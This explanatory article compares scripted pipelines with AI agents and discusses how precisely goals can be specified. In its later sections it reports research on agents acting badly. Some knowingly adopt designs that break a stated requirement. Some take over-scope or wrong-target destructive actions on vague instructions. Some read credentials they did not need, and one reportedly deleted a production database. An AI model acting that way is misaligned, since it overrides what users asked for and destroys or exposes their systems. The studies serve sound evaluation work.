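# Choosing between scripted pipelines and AI agents according to how precisely the goal can be stated

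## What is the difference between a scripted pipeline and an AI agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can draft a reply to a customer, but it cannot look up the customer's order or send the reply. To automate a whole task, a developer writes ordinary software around the model. In a scripted pipeline, which many developers call a workflow, that software sets the order of the steps in advance and may use a language model for some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, which tools to use and when to stop.

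### The parts

Both designs are built on the model call, in which a program sends the model a block of text, the prompt, and receives text back. The model keeps no memory of earlier calls. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the surrounding software therefore has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. Since November 2026 Anthropic has also offered "message threads", which let a developer's program send the conversation once and then send only what is new.

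A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email. The model produces structured text that names a tool and gives the details, for instance "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. Nothing happens until other software reads that text and acts on it, so a developer can always put a check between the request and the action.

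The software in between, called the harness, runs the model's loop and manages its tools, memory and permissions. Its design can matter a good deal. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, in which success ranged from 68% to 88%. The gap is only five tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Zaninotto, who audited 246 open-source repositories for his survey, adds that it is "about the only thing anyone has properly measured".

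What turns these parts into an agent is a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and the record so far.
2. The model proposes an action, in the form of a tool call.
3. The harness runs the action, or refuses it, and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the result and either proposes another action or ends the task.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop." The result of each tool call is the model's only evidence of whether its last action succeeded. Developers commonly add a stopping condition too, such as a maximum number of rounds, because the loop would otherwise continue indefinitely if the model failed to mark the task complete.

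### One refund request, built four ways

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a person must approve any refund above $100.

The oldest solution is plain code. The customer fills in a form with her order number and picks a reason from a menu. A program looks up the order, compares the date and price with the policy, and either pays or passes the case to an employee. The developer decided every step while writing the program, and the same form on the same order always produces the same result. But the program can't interpret an email written in the customer's own words, and a complaint that fits none of the menu's reasons goes under "other".

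Adding one model call to the code lets the customer write freely. The code sends her email to the model and asks for the order number and one of five reasons, in a set format. The original program takes these as input and still decides what happens next. If the model labels the cracked kettle "changed my mind", the code will apply the wrong rule.

A multi-step pipeline gives the model more to do. A first call classifies the message as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question. For a refund request, code fetches the order, and a second call compares the customer's account and photograph with the policy and returns "eligible", "not eligible" or "unclear". If the answer is "eligible", code checks the date and the price, then pays the refund or passes the case to an employee. A last call drafts the reply. The model's answers now determine which branch runs, but the developer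 wrote all the branches. If the message also mentions a second parcel that never arrived, the pipeline will ignore it unless the developer foresaw the combination.

An agent starts with the email, the policy and a set of tools for searching orders, reading the carrier's tracking data, writing to the customer, issuing refunds and handing the case to an employee. The model might search the orders, find two kettles, write to the customer to find out which one she means, check the tracking for the missing parcel, refund one kettle and pass the parcel to an employee. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance; the model chose each step after reading the previous result, and chose when to stop. It might also have made a mistake, such as refunding both kettles.

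A design's latitude is the range of choices it leaves to the model during a run, and this latitude grows from one version to the next. A developer can still narrow an agent's latitude without dictating its sequence of steps. For example, if the refund tool itself rejects any amount above $100 that lacks an employee's approval, the limit holds whatever order the model works in.

### Anthropic's distinction and its five patterns

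The usual reference for these terms is Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It uses "agentic systems" for everything above a single model call and divides them into workflows, which are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents, which are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". People had been using the word "agent" inconsistently. In a blog entry also titled *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition. He had even seen the word used for a single model with some tools.

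Anthropic distinguishes pipelines from agents by whether the code or the model decides the next step. Tool use and the number of model calls don't separate them, since a pipeline can use a dozen tools and an agent can finish in two rounds. Subject matter doesn't separate them either. Anthropic lists refund requests among its examples for a workflow, and later presents customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for agents.

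The post describes five workflow patterns. Prompt chaining splits a task into a sequence of calls, each working on the previous call's output, with optional checks in code between them. For example, a system might write an outline, check it against criteria and then write the document. Routing classifies an input and sends it to a specialized next step, as the first call in the refund pipeline does. Parallelization runs several calls at once and combines their outputs in code. The calls may handle different parts of a task, or all attempt the same task so that the code can compare or count their answers. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes and another critiques, alternating until the result is good enough. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks a task into parts, delegates them to other model calls and combines their results.

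The orchestrator-workers pattern fits awkwardly among the workflows. Anthropic says that its subtasks "aren't pre-defined", because in a programming job, for example, the number of files to change and the nature of each change depend on the request. The developer's code fixes an outline (divide, delegate, combine) and the model chooses the steps within it. Anthropic still classifies the pattern as a workflow. Its own Research feature has much the same structure, with a lead model that plans a search and starts several others to carry it out in parallel, yet Anthropic calls that a multi-agent system. The evaluator-optimizer pattern isn't entirely fixed in advance either, since the number of rounds can depend on a model's verdict.

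Later designs have made the distinction even less clear. InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses* describes a progression from linear chains of prompts to graphs with branches and retries, and more recently to harnesses that execute code. When the model writes that code, one short program can make several tool calls and filter the results before any of them return to the model, so the model rather than the harness decides which results to pass on. Anthropic reports that letting the model filter results this way raised the accuracy of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

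"Dynamic workflows" are the hardest case to classify. In *Dynamic workflows*, Vonk (2026) describes a system in which Claude writes a script that sets which agents start, in what order, and what happens to their answers. A separate program then runs the script. Vonk says "the script" decides what runs next, which would make the system a pipeline. But a model wrote that script for a single job, shortly before it ran. Dividing systems into pipelines and agents doesn't distinguish a coded plan that a developer tested for a month from one that a model wrote a minute ago.

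The always-on agents in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) have even more latitude. They run indefinitely across many sessions, and the model decides when to act as well as how. Giving a model more latitude does not require more agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) gives advice on when to use fewer subagents (helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job) and how to move their work into the main agent's loop.

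Many working systems deliberately combine the two designs, fixing some steps in code and leaving others to an agent. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares these hybrids to an assembly line, where someone designs the overall flow in advance and skilled workers make the decisions at each station. The refund pipeline would become a hybrid if an agent investigated the "unclear" cases while code kept control of the payment.

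### What Anthropic's later note revised

In late November 2026, several YouTube channels said Anthropic had told developers to stop building agents. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, checked the claim against the company's posts and quotes the editor's note that now opens the 2024 post. It reads "much of the tooling landscape described in this post has changed since December 2024" and links the change to no revision of the post's definitions. The note also refers readers to an account of how Anthropic built Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. That account, apparently Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), is about how to engineer harnesses, and in particular how their built-in assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated.

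Ganglani concludes that Anthropic's advice has not changed either. He is right about the definitions, but the recommended starting point has changed. The company's March 2026 guide still contrasts an agent, which decides which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop, with a workflow, which sets the overall flow. In 2024 Anthropic told developers to start with simple prompts and add multi-step systems only when those fell short. In 2026 it suggests first trying a planned pipeline as a single agent, with the steps written into its prompt, and splitting it up only if the agent proves unreliable. The guide also lists three common patterns, down from five in the 2024 post, and orchestrator-workers is one of the two omitted.

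### Fixed order, variable output

A pipeline of plain code is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Adding a step that calls a language model removes this guarantee, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. An email that complains of both a torn box and a late delivery might be classified as damage one day and as delay the next, and a pipeline that branches on the answer will then take a different route. Developers sometimes use this variation deliberately. For example, the "voting" form of parallelization runs one task several times to get diverse answers.

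The developer knows every route a scripted pipeline can take. The refund pipeline has six: technical problem, general question, not eligible, unclear, eligible and paid, and eligible but passed to an employee. The developer can test each one and rule out a seventh, but can't make a complete list of routes for an agent with five tools and no limit on rounds.

A scripted pipeline can make mistakes even when its possible sequences of steps are known. If each of its three model calls were correct 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be correct about 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). The pipeline would make at least one mistake on roughly nine refund requests in a hundred. Checks in code can catch some of these, such as a refund larger than the price of the item, but will usually miss a plausible misreading of the customer's complaint. Agents run the same risk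 over a number of steps that isn't known beforehand, and Anthropic warns that their errors can compound.

So a developer can fix the order of steps in a pipeline and still leave some judgments to the model, or let an agent choose the order and still impose a hard limit on payments. Even the kettle case involves separate decisions about the order of the steps, what counts as damage, how much money can go out without approval, and when to close the case. The shop's managers could make some of these decisions, the developer others, and the model the rest while the customer waits. Which decisions should someone make in advance, and who should make them?

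## What does it take to state an intent precisely?

A system can follow a decision made in advance only if the person who made it has stated it. The kettle shop can do this in three ways. A procedure specification gives the steps in sequence: look up the order, check the date, check the price, pay. An outcome specification defines a correct result, such as that the customer has received the price of the damaged item once and the accounts show why. A constraint forbids or requires something regardless of the steps the system takes. For example, it can forbid refunds above $100 without an employee's approval.

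Someone can be precise about a task's steps, its result or its limits while being vague about the other two. A bookkeeper may know that she wants every payment on the bank statement matched to an order, but not know how to trace the last dozen payments. A shop owner who can't state either the steps or the result of a task may still be certain that nobody should email a customer's address to a stranger.

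People who know a job well tend to leave its constraints unsaid. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote short Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. A third prompted the model however they liked. Another third first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template that also asked for properties that must always hold, forbidden behavior, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The programs failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests with free prompting, 19.7 with the light template and 11.4 with the long one.

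The model is old, and only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The long template's advantage was not statistically significant after adjusting for the task and correcting for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also covered rules that the researchers considered plausible but had not told the participants, so some of the failures were just different guesses about those rules. Still, the failure rate fell most, from 93% to 31%, in tests of properties that must always hold. The longer template probably made people settle questions that they would otherwise have left to the model.

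Writing a procedure down doesn't guarantee that it will be followed. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, found that a bug-fixing method gave no improvement when written as prose instructions, but gave a gain of 14 to 22 percentage points when software ran it as a validated process.

### Known steps and checkable results

The choice between a scripted pipeline and an agent depends heavily on whether anyone knows the steps and whether anyone can check the result.

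| | Checkable result | Result that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Known steps | Entering supplier invoices in the accounts, where the totals must match. Use a scripted pipeline. | Writing a weekly digest of customer complaints. Use a scripted pipeline, and have a person read the digest. |
| Unknown steps | Repairing a program so that its failing tests pass. Use an agent, and let the tests decide when it has finished. | Finding out why regular customers are leaving. Use an agent to gather evidence, and have a person draw the conclusions. |

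A model may be useful for reading the invoices, but letting it choose the order of the steps gains little, since the order never changes. In program repair, by contrast, nobody can say beforehand which files the agent will need to open, but the tests either pass or fail, and each failure helps the agent decide what to try next. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a strict version of this arrangement, in which a coding agent edits a program, runs a verifier, reads the errors and repeats until the program passes.

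For the complaint digest, code can collect the week's messages, group them by product and ask a model to summarize each group. Code can also confirm that every quoted complaint exists, but it can't check whether the digest picked out what matters. Using an agent wouldn't solve that problem, and would add uncertainty about which complaints it had read. Explaining why customers left is the hardest case, because even a convincing explanation may be wrong. It often helps to separate out a part with a checkable result, such as a list of everyone who ordered monthly last year and has ordered nothing since June.

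Unknown steps call for an agent, even when the intent is clear. A failing test is a very clear statement of intent, and it suits an agent. The digest suits a pipeline even though its goal is vague. Both cases contradict the common rule of thumb to use a script when the intent is clear and an agent when it is vague. Following the rule would lead to the right choice for investigating why customers leave, but for the wrong reason. That task suits an agent because its steps are unknown, and the vagueness of the result is a reason to be careful with the agent's conclusions.

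A vague description of the desired result causes problems for both designs. Suppose the shop's manager says to "refund reasonable requests". A developer building a pipeline has to guess what "reasonable" means, and the code then applies that guess to every customer. If the guess is wrong, the mistake is at least consistent, and the manager can find it in one place. An agent decides afresh each time, so two customers with the same complaint may get different answers. It could ask the manager what she meant, but agents often guess instead.

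Even a precisely specified outcome needs something to enforce it. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe agents that consider a design that meets a stated requirement, then choose one that doesn't. In one task, a function had to repair the failed fields in a record while preserving the good ones. The agent chose a design that could overwrite good fields, which it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of its 69 tests. Wang and Zhang then made agents list such departures before writing any code and recheck each one against the task description. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised the success rate on a set of long programming tasks from 44% to 50%. The gain is useful, but half the tasks still failed, so a developer can't rely on the agent to check its own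 compliance.

### Controlling behavior or controlling output

Ouchi (1979) presented a very similar table for management in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, which examines how an organization can keep its employees working toward its objectives. He argued that an organization can measure essentially two things, what employees do and what they produce, and that the right choice between them depends on how well managers understand the process and how well they can measure its results.

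In a tin-can plant, managers understand the process perfectly, so a supervisor who sees every step done properly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, markdowns and profit margins. A corporate research laboratory has neither advantage, because no set of rules reliably leads to discoveries and the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades.

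Engineers on the Apollo moon program could both specify every step and tell whether the mission had succeeded, since the capsule either came back or didn't. Ouchi says that an organization in this position should choose whichever is cheaper, controlling the steps or checking the result. For Apollo, this meant having hundreds of ground controllers monitor each step, because one failure would have cost so much. Similarly, a developer who knows the steps and can check the result should set the steps in advance if a single bad run would be ruinous, because a check at the end would come too late.

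The analogy fails for the tin-can plant, the case closest to a scripted pipeline. Model calls can go wrong even in a fixed order, so the pipeline's developer has to inspect the output as well as the procedure.

The laboratory has no good counterpart either. Ouchi's solution there is "clan" control, in which the organization selects people whose long training has given them the right values, then relies on professional rituals to maintain those values. A developer can choose among models but usually had no hand in training them, and can't count on years of shared membership. But Ouchi was writing about people with objectives of their own, who may resent close monitoring and work less willingly under it. A developer who logs every tool call pays for storage and reviewers' time but doesn't have to worry about morale.

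### Deciding in advance or case by case

Ouchi's table leaves out how often a task comes up, which legal theory covers more fully. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, with standards, whose content is set afterwards, when a court judges what someone did. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

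The rule takes more effort to create than the standard, since someone has to work out in advance which speed is safe. Under the standard, every driver has to work out what it requires, and every court has to settle the question again. When a law governs conduct that happens constantly, the effort of writing a rule is small per case, and the rule saves effort each time it applies. For rare and varied conduct, most of the effort of writing a rule would go into situations that never arise.

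Deciding in advance breaks even after F / (s − r) cases, where F is the extra time it takes to decide in advance, s is the time per case to decide afterwards, and r is the time per case to apply a ready-made rule. Suppose a refund pipeline takes 36 hours longer to build than an agent, but each refund then needs one minute of an employee's attention instead of four. The pipeline breaks even after 720 refunds (2,160 minutes divided by 3). A shop with 30 refunds a week reaches that number in 24 weeks, while a shop with two a month takes 30 years.

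Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how complex it is. Both rules and standards can be short or elaborate, so a shop that decides in advance doesn't have to write hundreds of branches, but it does have to accept that its rules will fit some cases badly. A shop with a 30-day limit on refunds will turn away a customer whose parcel spent five weeks at a neighbor's house, though it might give the refund under a standard of "within a reasonable time."

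Courts can review how a legal standard is applied, but when an agent decides that a refund request is reasonable and pays it, often nobody reviews the decision. Court rulings also guide later cases, whereas a model's decision doesn't guide later ones unless someone records it and the harness gives the model that record. A shop that uses an agent in place of a rule therefore has to build its own system of review and precedent, which adds to the cost per case.

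### Contracts that leave things out

Neither a rule nor a standard will cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's stated objective to a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party should do in every possible circumstance, and real contracts are almost never complete. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

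Contract drafters can't foresee everything, find it too expensive to write down all that they do foresee, and omit terms that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to all of these reasons in the design of AI objectives, and conclude that misstated objectives are routine and largely unavoidable.

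Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will ignore it, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract pays her by the box will walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it either. Law and custom add implied terms to it, and she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

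Another lesson from the economics of contracts is that specifying only what is easy to measure can backfire. A school that pays its teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less of everything else. A support agent whose only stated goal is to close tickets may close them without solving the customers' problems. A precise outcome specification that covers only half of what the shop wants can therefore do more harm than a looser one that also mentions the rest.

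Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note one flaw in their analogy. A human contractor has her own interests and needs an incentive to serve the client, while an AI system has, in principle, the goal its designer gave it. They add that this difference shrinks when the stated goal departs from the intended one, because the system then pursues the stated goal at the expense of the intended one.

Language models also differ from the robot of 2018, which learned only from a numerical reward. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can often supply common implied terms, including the one about vases. But general reading won't reveal terms specific to one business, such as this shop's practice of never refusing a refund to the school across the road.

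### A ladder of checkable specifications

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, deals with how to make an outcome specification exact enough for a machine to check. He arranges the options from partial to complete:

- A test gives one input and its correct output.
- A code contract states a condition that software checks whenever the program runs, whatever the input.
- A logical contract states the condition in a language such as Dafny, so that a verifier can prove that it holds for all possible inputs.
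- A domain-specific language is a specialized notation in which the specification is complete enough for software to generate the correct program from it. One such system has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats.

The request "remove duplicates from this list of numbers" could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that occurs more than once. Suppose the user wants the latter. She could write a test: given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, return 1, 3, 4. This settles which meaning she meant, but a program could pass the test and still fail on other lists. A code contract covers every list by requiring that each number in the output occur exactly once in the input, and that each number that occurs exactly once in the input be in the output.

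Lahiri uses this contract to show how a formal condition removes ambiguity, and it does rule out the wrong reading. But neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the output, so the contract also accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, an error that a simple test would have caught.

He proposes two measures that can expose such gaps. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. The contract accepts [1, 3, 4], so it is sound on this example. If the altered outputs are [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3] and [1, 1, 3, 4], it rejects two of the three, so its completeness is two thirds. Expert reviewers also missed such a gap when they gave a "strong" rating to a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty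 result always satisfied it.

Software can check a program against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification matches what she wanted. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, makes this easier by showing her examples where candidate programs disagree and asking her to approve or reject each one. In a study of 15 professional developers, they correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with the tool, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but approving an example is easier than writing a logical formula.

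Many business tasks will never be specified with complete precision. For example, a kettle shop can collect 50 old emails with the right decision for each, and use code to check that no refund exceeds the price paid, but nobody has a formula for a courteous reply.

### Four contracts for one travel booking

A result can be correct when the action that produced it was not permitted. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, illustrate this with the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." A system could find an excellent flight and still have no business buying it. They propose that the system first turn the request into four "contracts", which people can inspect:

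- The semantic contract says what the request means. It identifies the traveler, the trip and the new meeting time, and requires arrival before the meeting.
- The evidentiary contract says which information the system may rely on, such as the current booking record, the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old.
- The procedural contract says how to proceed: retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, compare fares, hold a fare if the rules allow it, and release the hold if nobody approves the purchase.
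- The institutional contract says who may authorize what. The system may rebook alone only for domestic travel in the same cabin, with a fare difference below a set cap. International trips go to a person.

Together these define the delegation envelope, the set of actions the system may take without asking.

A closure gap is whatever a contract fails to settle. Armesto and Kolb define it as one minus the probability that the contract is specific enough for the action. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the system has identified the right traveler and meeting, but only a 60% chance that it has established which travel policy is in force. The semantic gap is 0.05 and the evidentiary gap is 0.40. The system should find the current policy, since searching longer for flights would reduce neither gap. A large semantic gap calls for a question to the user, and a large institutional gap calls for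 someone's approval.

In terms of procedure, outcome and constraints, the semantic contract mostly describes the outcome, and the evidentiary and institutional contracts are mostly constraints. Evidence is worth treating separately because it is easy to forget. A refund pipeline whose steps are all correct will still apply last year's policy, with no error message, if nobody replaces the policy file.

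Armesto and Kolb's proposal is a framework and a research agenda without experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops related systems. They suggest testing whether filling such gaps works better than giving the model more time to search. A developer would have to estimate the gaps from rough signs such as repeated clarifying questions or conflicting documents. They also concede that some norms are unspoken or disputed, and that writing the contracts could itself become a burden.

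### Is a full specification as much work as the program?

Programmers often object that writing a specification precise enough to determine a program is as much work as writing the program. At the top of Lahiri's ladder, the specification practically is the program, but lower down it can be much shorter. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a 926-word description of a simple coding agent. Claude Code built a working agent, which then built another from the same description. Monperrus advises writing what the program should do rather than how, and giving the text to two independent implementers, since any disagreement between their programs reveals an ambiguity.

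The experiment makes specification look easier than it usually is. A coding agent is a familiar kind of program, so the model could probably fill many gaps in those 926 words from convention, as the box mover does with her contract. An unusual program would need a longer text. Monperrus checked the results by hand and reports that smaller and earlier models fail at the task. He leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words.

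Models can also do some of the drafting. In *SpecFirst* (2026), agents specify a program's behavior in a separate stage before writing any code. *Specula* (2026) uses models to write formal specifications of existing software in order to find bugs. Its results depend heavily on the quality of the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Specula cost a seventeenth as much per module as with the stronger Opus 4.8, but it found no bugs. Even a good draft needs to be read by someone who knows what the business wants.

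The harder part of the objection is that people often discover what they want only when they see a result. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an order system that uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for those that close because nobody paid in time. Someone asks for a separate "expired" status for the unpaid orders. An agent can add it throughout the code quickly, but someone still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives just after an order expires, and how to handle refunds already in progress and old records that don't show why an order closed. The request didn't cover these cases because nobody had yet worked out the answers.

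Wang and Liu conclude that agents reduce the work of building software, but that deciding what the software should do is still difficult. They suggest refining a specification step by step, which they present as a hypothesis to test.

The objection is a good argument against trying to finish a specification before work begins, but a weaker one against writing specifications at all. The shop can state many of its constraints on the first day, without seeing a prototype, such as never paying the same refund twice. It can then run the system on old cases, with payments switched off, and turn each wrong decision into a test. After a few weeks it will have an outcome specification that nobody there could have written at the start. In the meantime, its instructions will have gaps that the model will have to handle.

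## What do agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

Suppose the kettle shop's owner tells an agent to "delete the old backup", and the server holds three old backups. The agent could ask which one she means, or pick one and delete it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often agents do each, and the results depend heavily on what the instruction leaves out.

### Thirty-two wordings of the same request

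Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, collected 69 routine jobs from the running of software systems, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They modeled each job on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behavior of a tool. For every job they produced 32 wordings of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary three things separately:

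- Clarity of the action has four levels. The clearest wording states the whole action, while vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is in live use.
- Certainty of the target also has four levels. The clearest wording gives the object's full name, and the vaguest uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how much a mistaken action can affect, has two levels. The wording places the job either on a contained system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

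The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so systematic differences in behavior must come from the instruction.

To score a run, a program records the state of the system before and after, including files, command logs and changes in connected services. It checks the differences against two lists for that job, one of objects the agent should change and one of objects it must leave alone. A run is a safe success if the agent performed only the intended action on the intended object. It has a wrong target if the agent acted on some other object. It is over scope if the agent went further than the job required, for example with a broader or more destructive command, and a single command can cause both failures.

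Ji and colleagues ran the test, called UnderSpecBench, on three models in three harnesses. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers turned confirmation off, so nobody could stop a command before it ran.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over scope | Wrong target or over scope | Same, as a share of runs where the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
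| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's best-known figure is that agents violated a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of cases, but its abstract gives this as a share of "runs" and its introduction as a share of "acted runs". The results show that the introduction is right. In OpenCode, for example, Haiku overstepped in 27.9% of all runs and succeeded safely in 19.8%, so it acted in 47.7%, and 27.9 is 58% of 47.7. As a share of all runs, violations range from 27.0% to 46.3%. (Another published column, for runs in which the agent neither did the job nor overstepped,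 can't be right, since it would bring Haiku's total to 117%.)

So when these agents acted, they were more likely to overstep than to do only what the user wanted. But this doesn't predict how often accidents happen at work, because only one wording in 32 was fully explicit.

Safe successes fell most when the instruction was vague about the target. They made up 67.9% of the agents' actions when the instruction named the object in full, but only 8.6% with the vaguest references, when 75.1% of actions hit a wrong target. An agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% of actions to 29.4%.

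Agents also asked questions most reliably when the target was missing, and all five combinations asked more often as the target became less certain. The pattern was less regular as the action became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30% of runs at the clearest level, then in 34%, 63% and 50% at successively vaguer levels. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a question someone can answer, such as which of three backups to delete. "Sort out the storage" doesn't give it a list of options like this, so at the vaguest level the agent goes back to guessing or stops without asking. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the results.

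Agents acted almost as often when the wording suggested a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it suggested a contained one (65.5%). A new employee would probably be more careful after reading the word "production". The comparison used only two levels of stakes and took place on simulated systems, so it may understate how agents respond to stronger warnings. Still, in 2026 an agent given a job on a test system reportedly deleted the production database of a real company, PocketOS.

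How often agents went over scope also depended on what the job let them change. On jobs that change one self-contained object, such as a branch or a stored file, they went over scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of job. On jobs involving shared controls, the rate was 60% for deployment and traffic and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. A traffic rule, for example, affects every service behind it, even if the user mentioned only one.

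The harness affected how often a model asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking an explicit option. DeepSeek-V4 hardly ever asked. It had the most safe successes but also the most violations, so a benchmark that counted only completed jobs would have ranked it first.

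### Missing goals, missing context and missing limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when an instruction omits a constraint that seems too obvious to mention. According to section two, this is the gap people are most likely to leave, and UnderSpecBench doesn't cover it. *AM-BENCH* uses seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory or reporting on access logs. One version is complete, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous (open to several readings) or missing. Five models, each run in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs.

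An evaluator checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints of the complete version. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run normally counted as unfinished if the agent stopped to ask one. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

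| What the instruction lacked | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Asked a question | Estimated to do both if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
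| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the instruction lacked a clear goal. When it lacked clear context, they also used an average of about 67,000 more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than with the complete instruction, probably because they were searching for the right files. When it left out constraints, they finished as often as with the complete instruction but broke those constraints nearly every time.

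The zero in the last row needs careful reading because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules that nobody had told them, and no system can obey every unstated rule. But most people would follow some of these rules without being told. In one task, an agent creating a storage bucket left a packet of root credentials alone when it had the complete instructions. When the prohibition was left out, it read the packet in all three runs. A model that would go around the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example may still open a file of passwords that it doesn't need.

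Checking the finished work does not reveal the problem either. In the access-log task, one model read secret material in some runs but not in others, yet all twelve of its reports were identical byte for byte.

The estimated benefit of answers is far larger for unfinished work than for broken constraints, mainly because agents rarely asked when constraints were missing. The gain is roughly the share of runs in which the agent asks, multiplied by how much an answer improves those runs. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and an answer would have raised the success rate of those runs by about 75 points, for an overall gain of 24 points. When constraints were missing, an answer would have raised it by 65 points, but agents had no reason to suspect that there were any constraints and asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the overall gain was 3 points.

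These estimates are generous because they assume that one answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had been given that information at the start.

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three categories, but for goals the order reversed once someone answered the agent's questions. An agent tends to notice when it has no goal, but it can choose one reading of an ambiguous goal and carry on, and it asked less than half as often when the goal was ambiguous. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that vague wording was hard for programming agents. GPT-4o, an old model by now, solved 89% of short programming problems from clear descriptions, about 10% when the goal or a technical condition was missing, and 7% when a vague term replaced a precise one. The difference between 10% and 7% is only five or six problems,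 so it is weak evidence that vague terms are worse than missing facts, but better evidence that they are no easier to handle.

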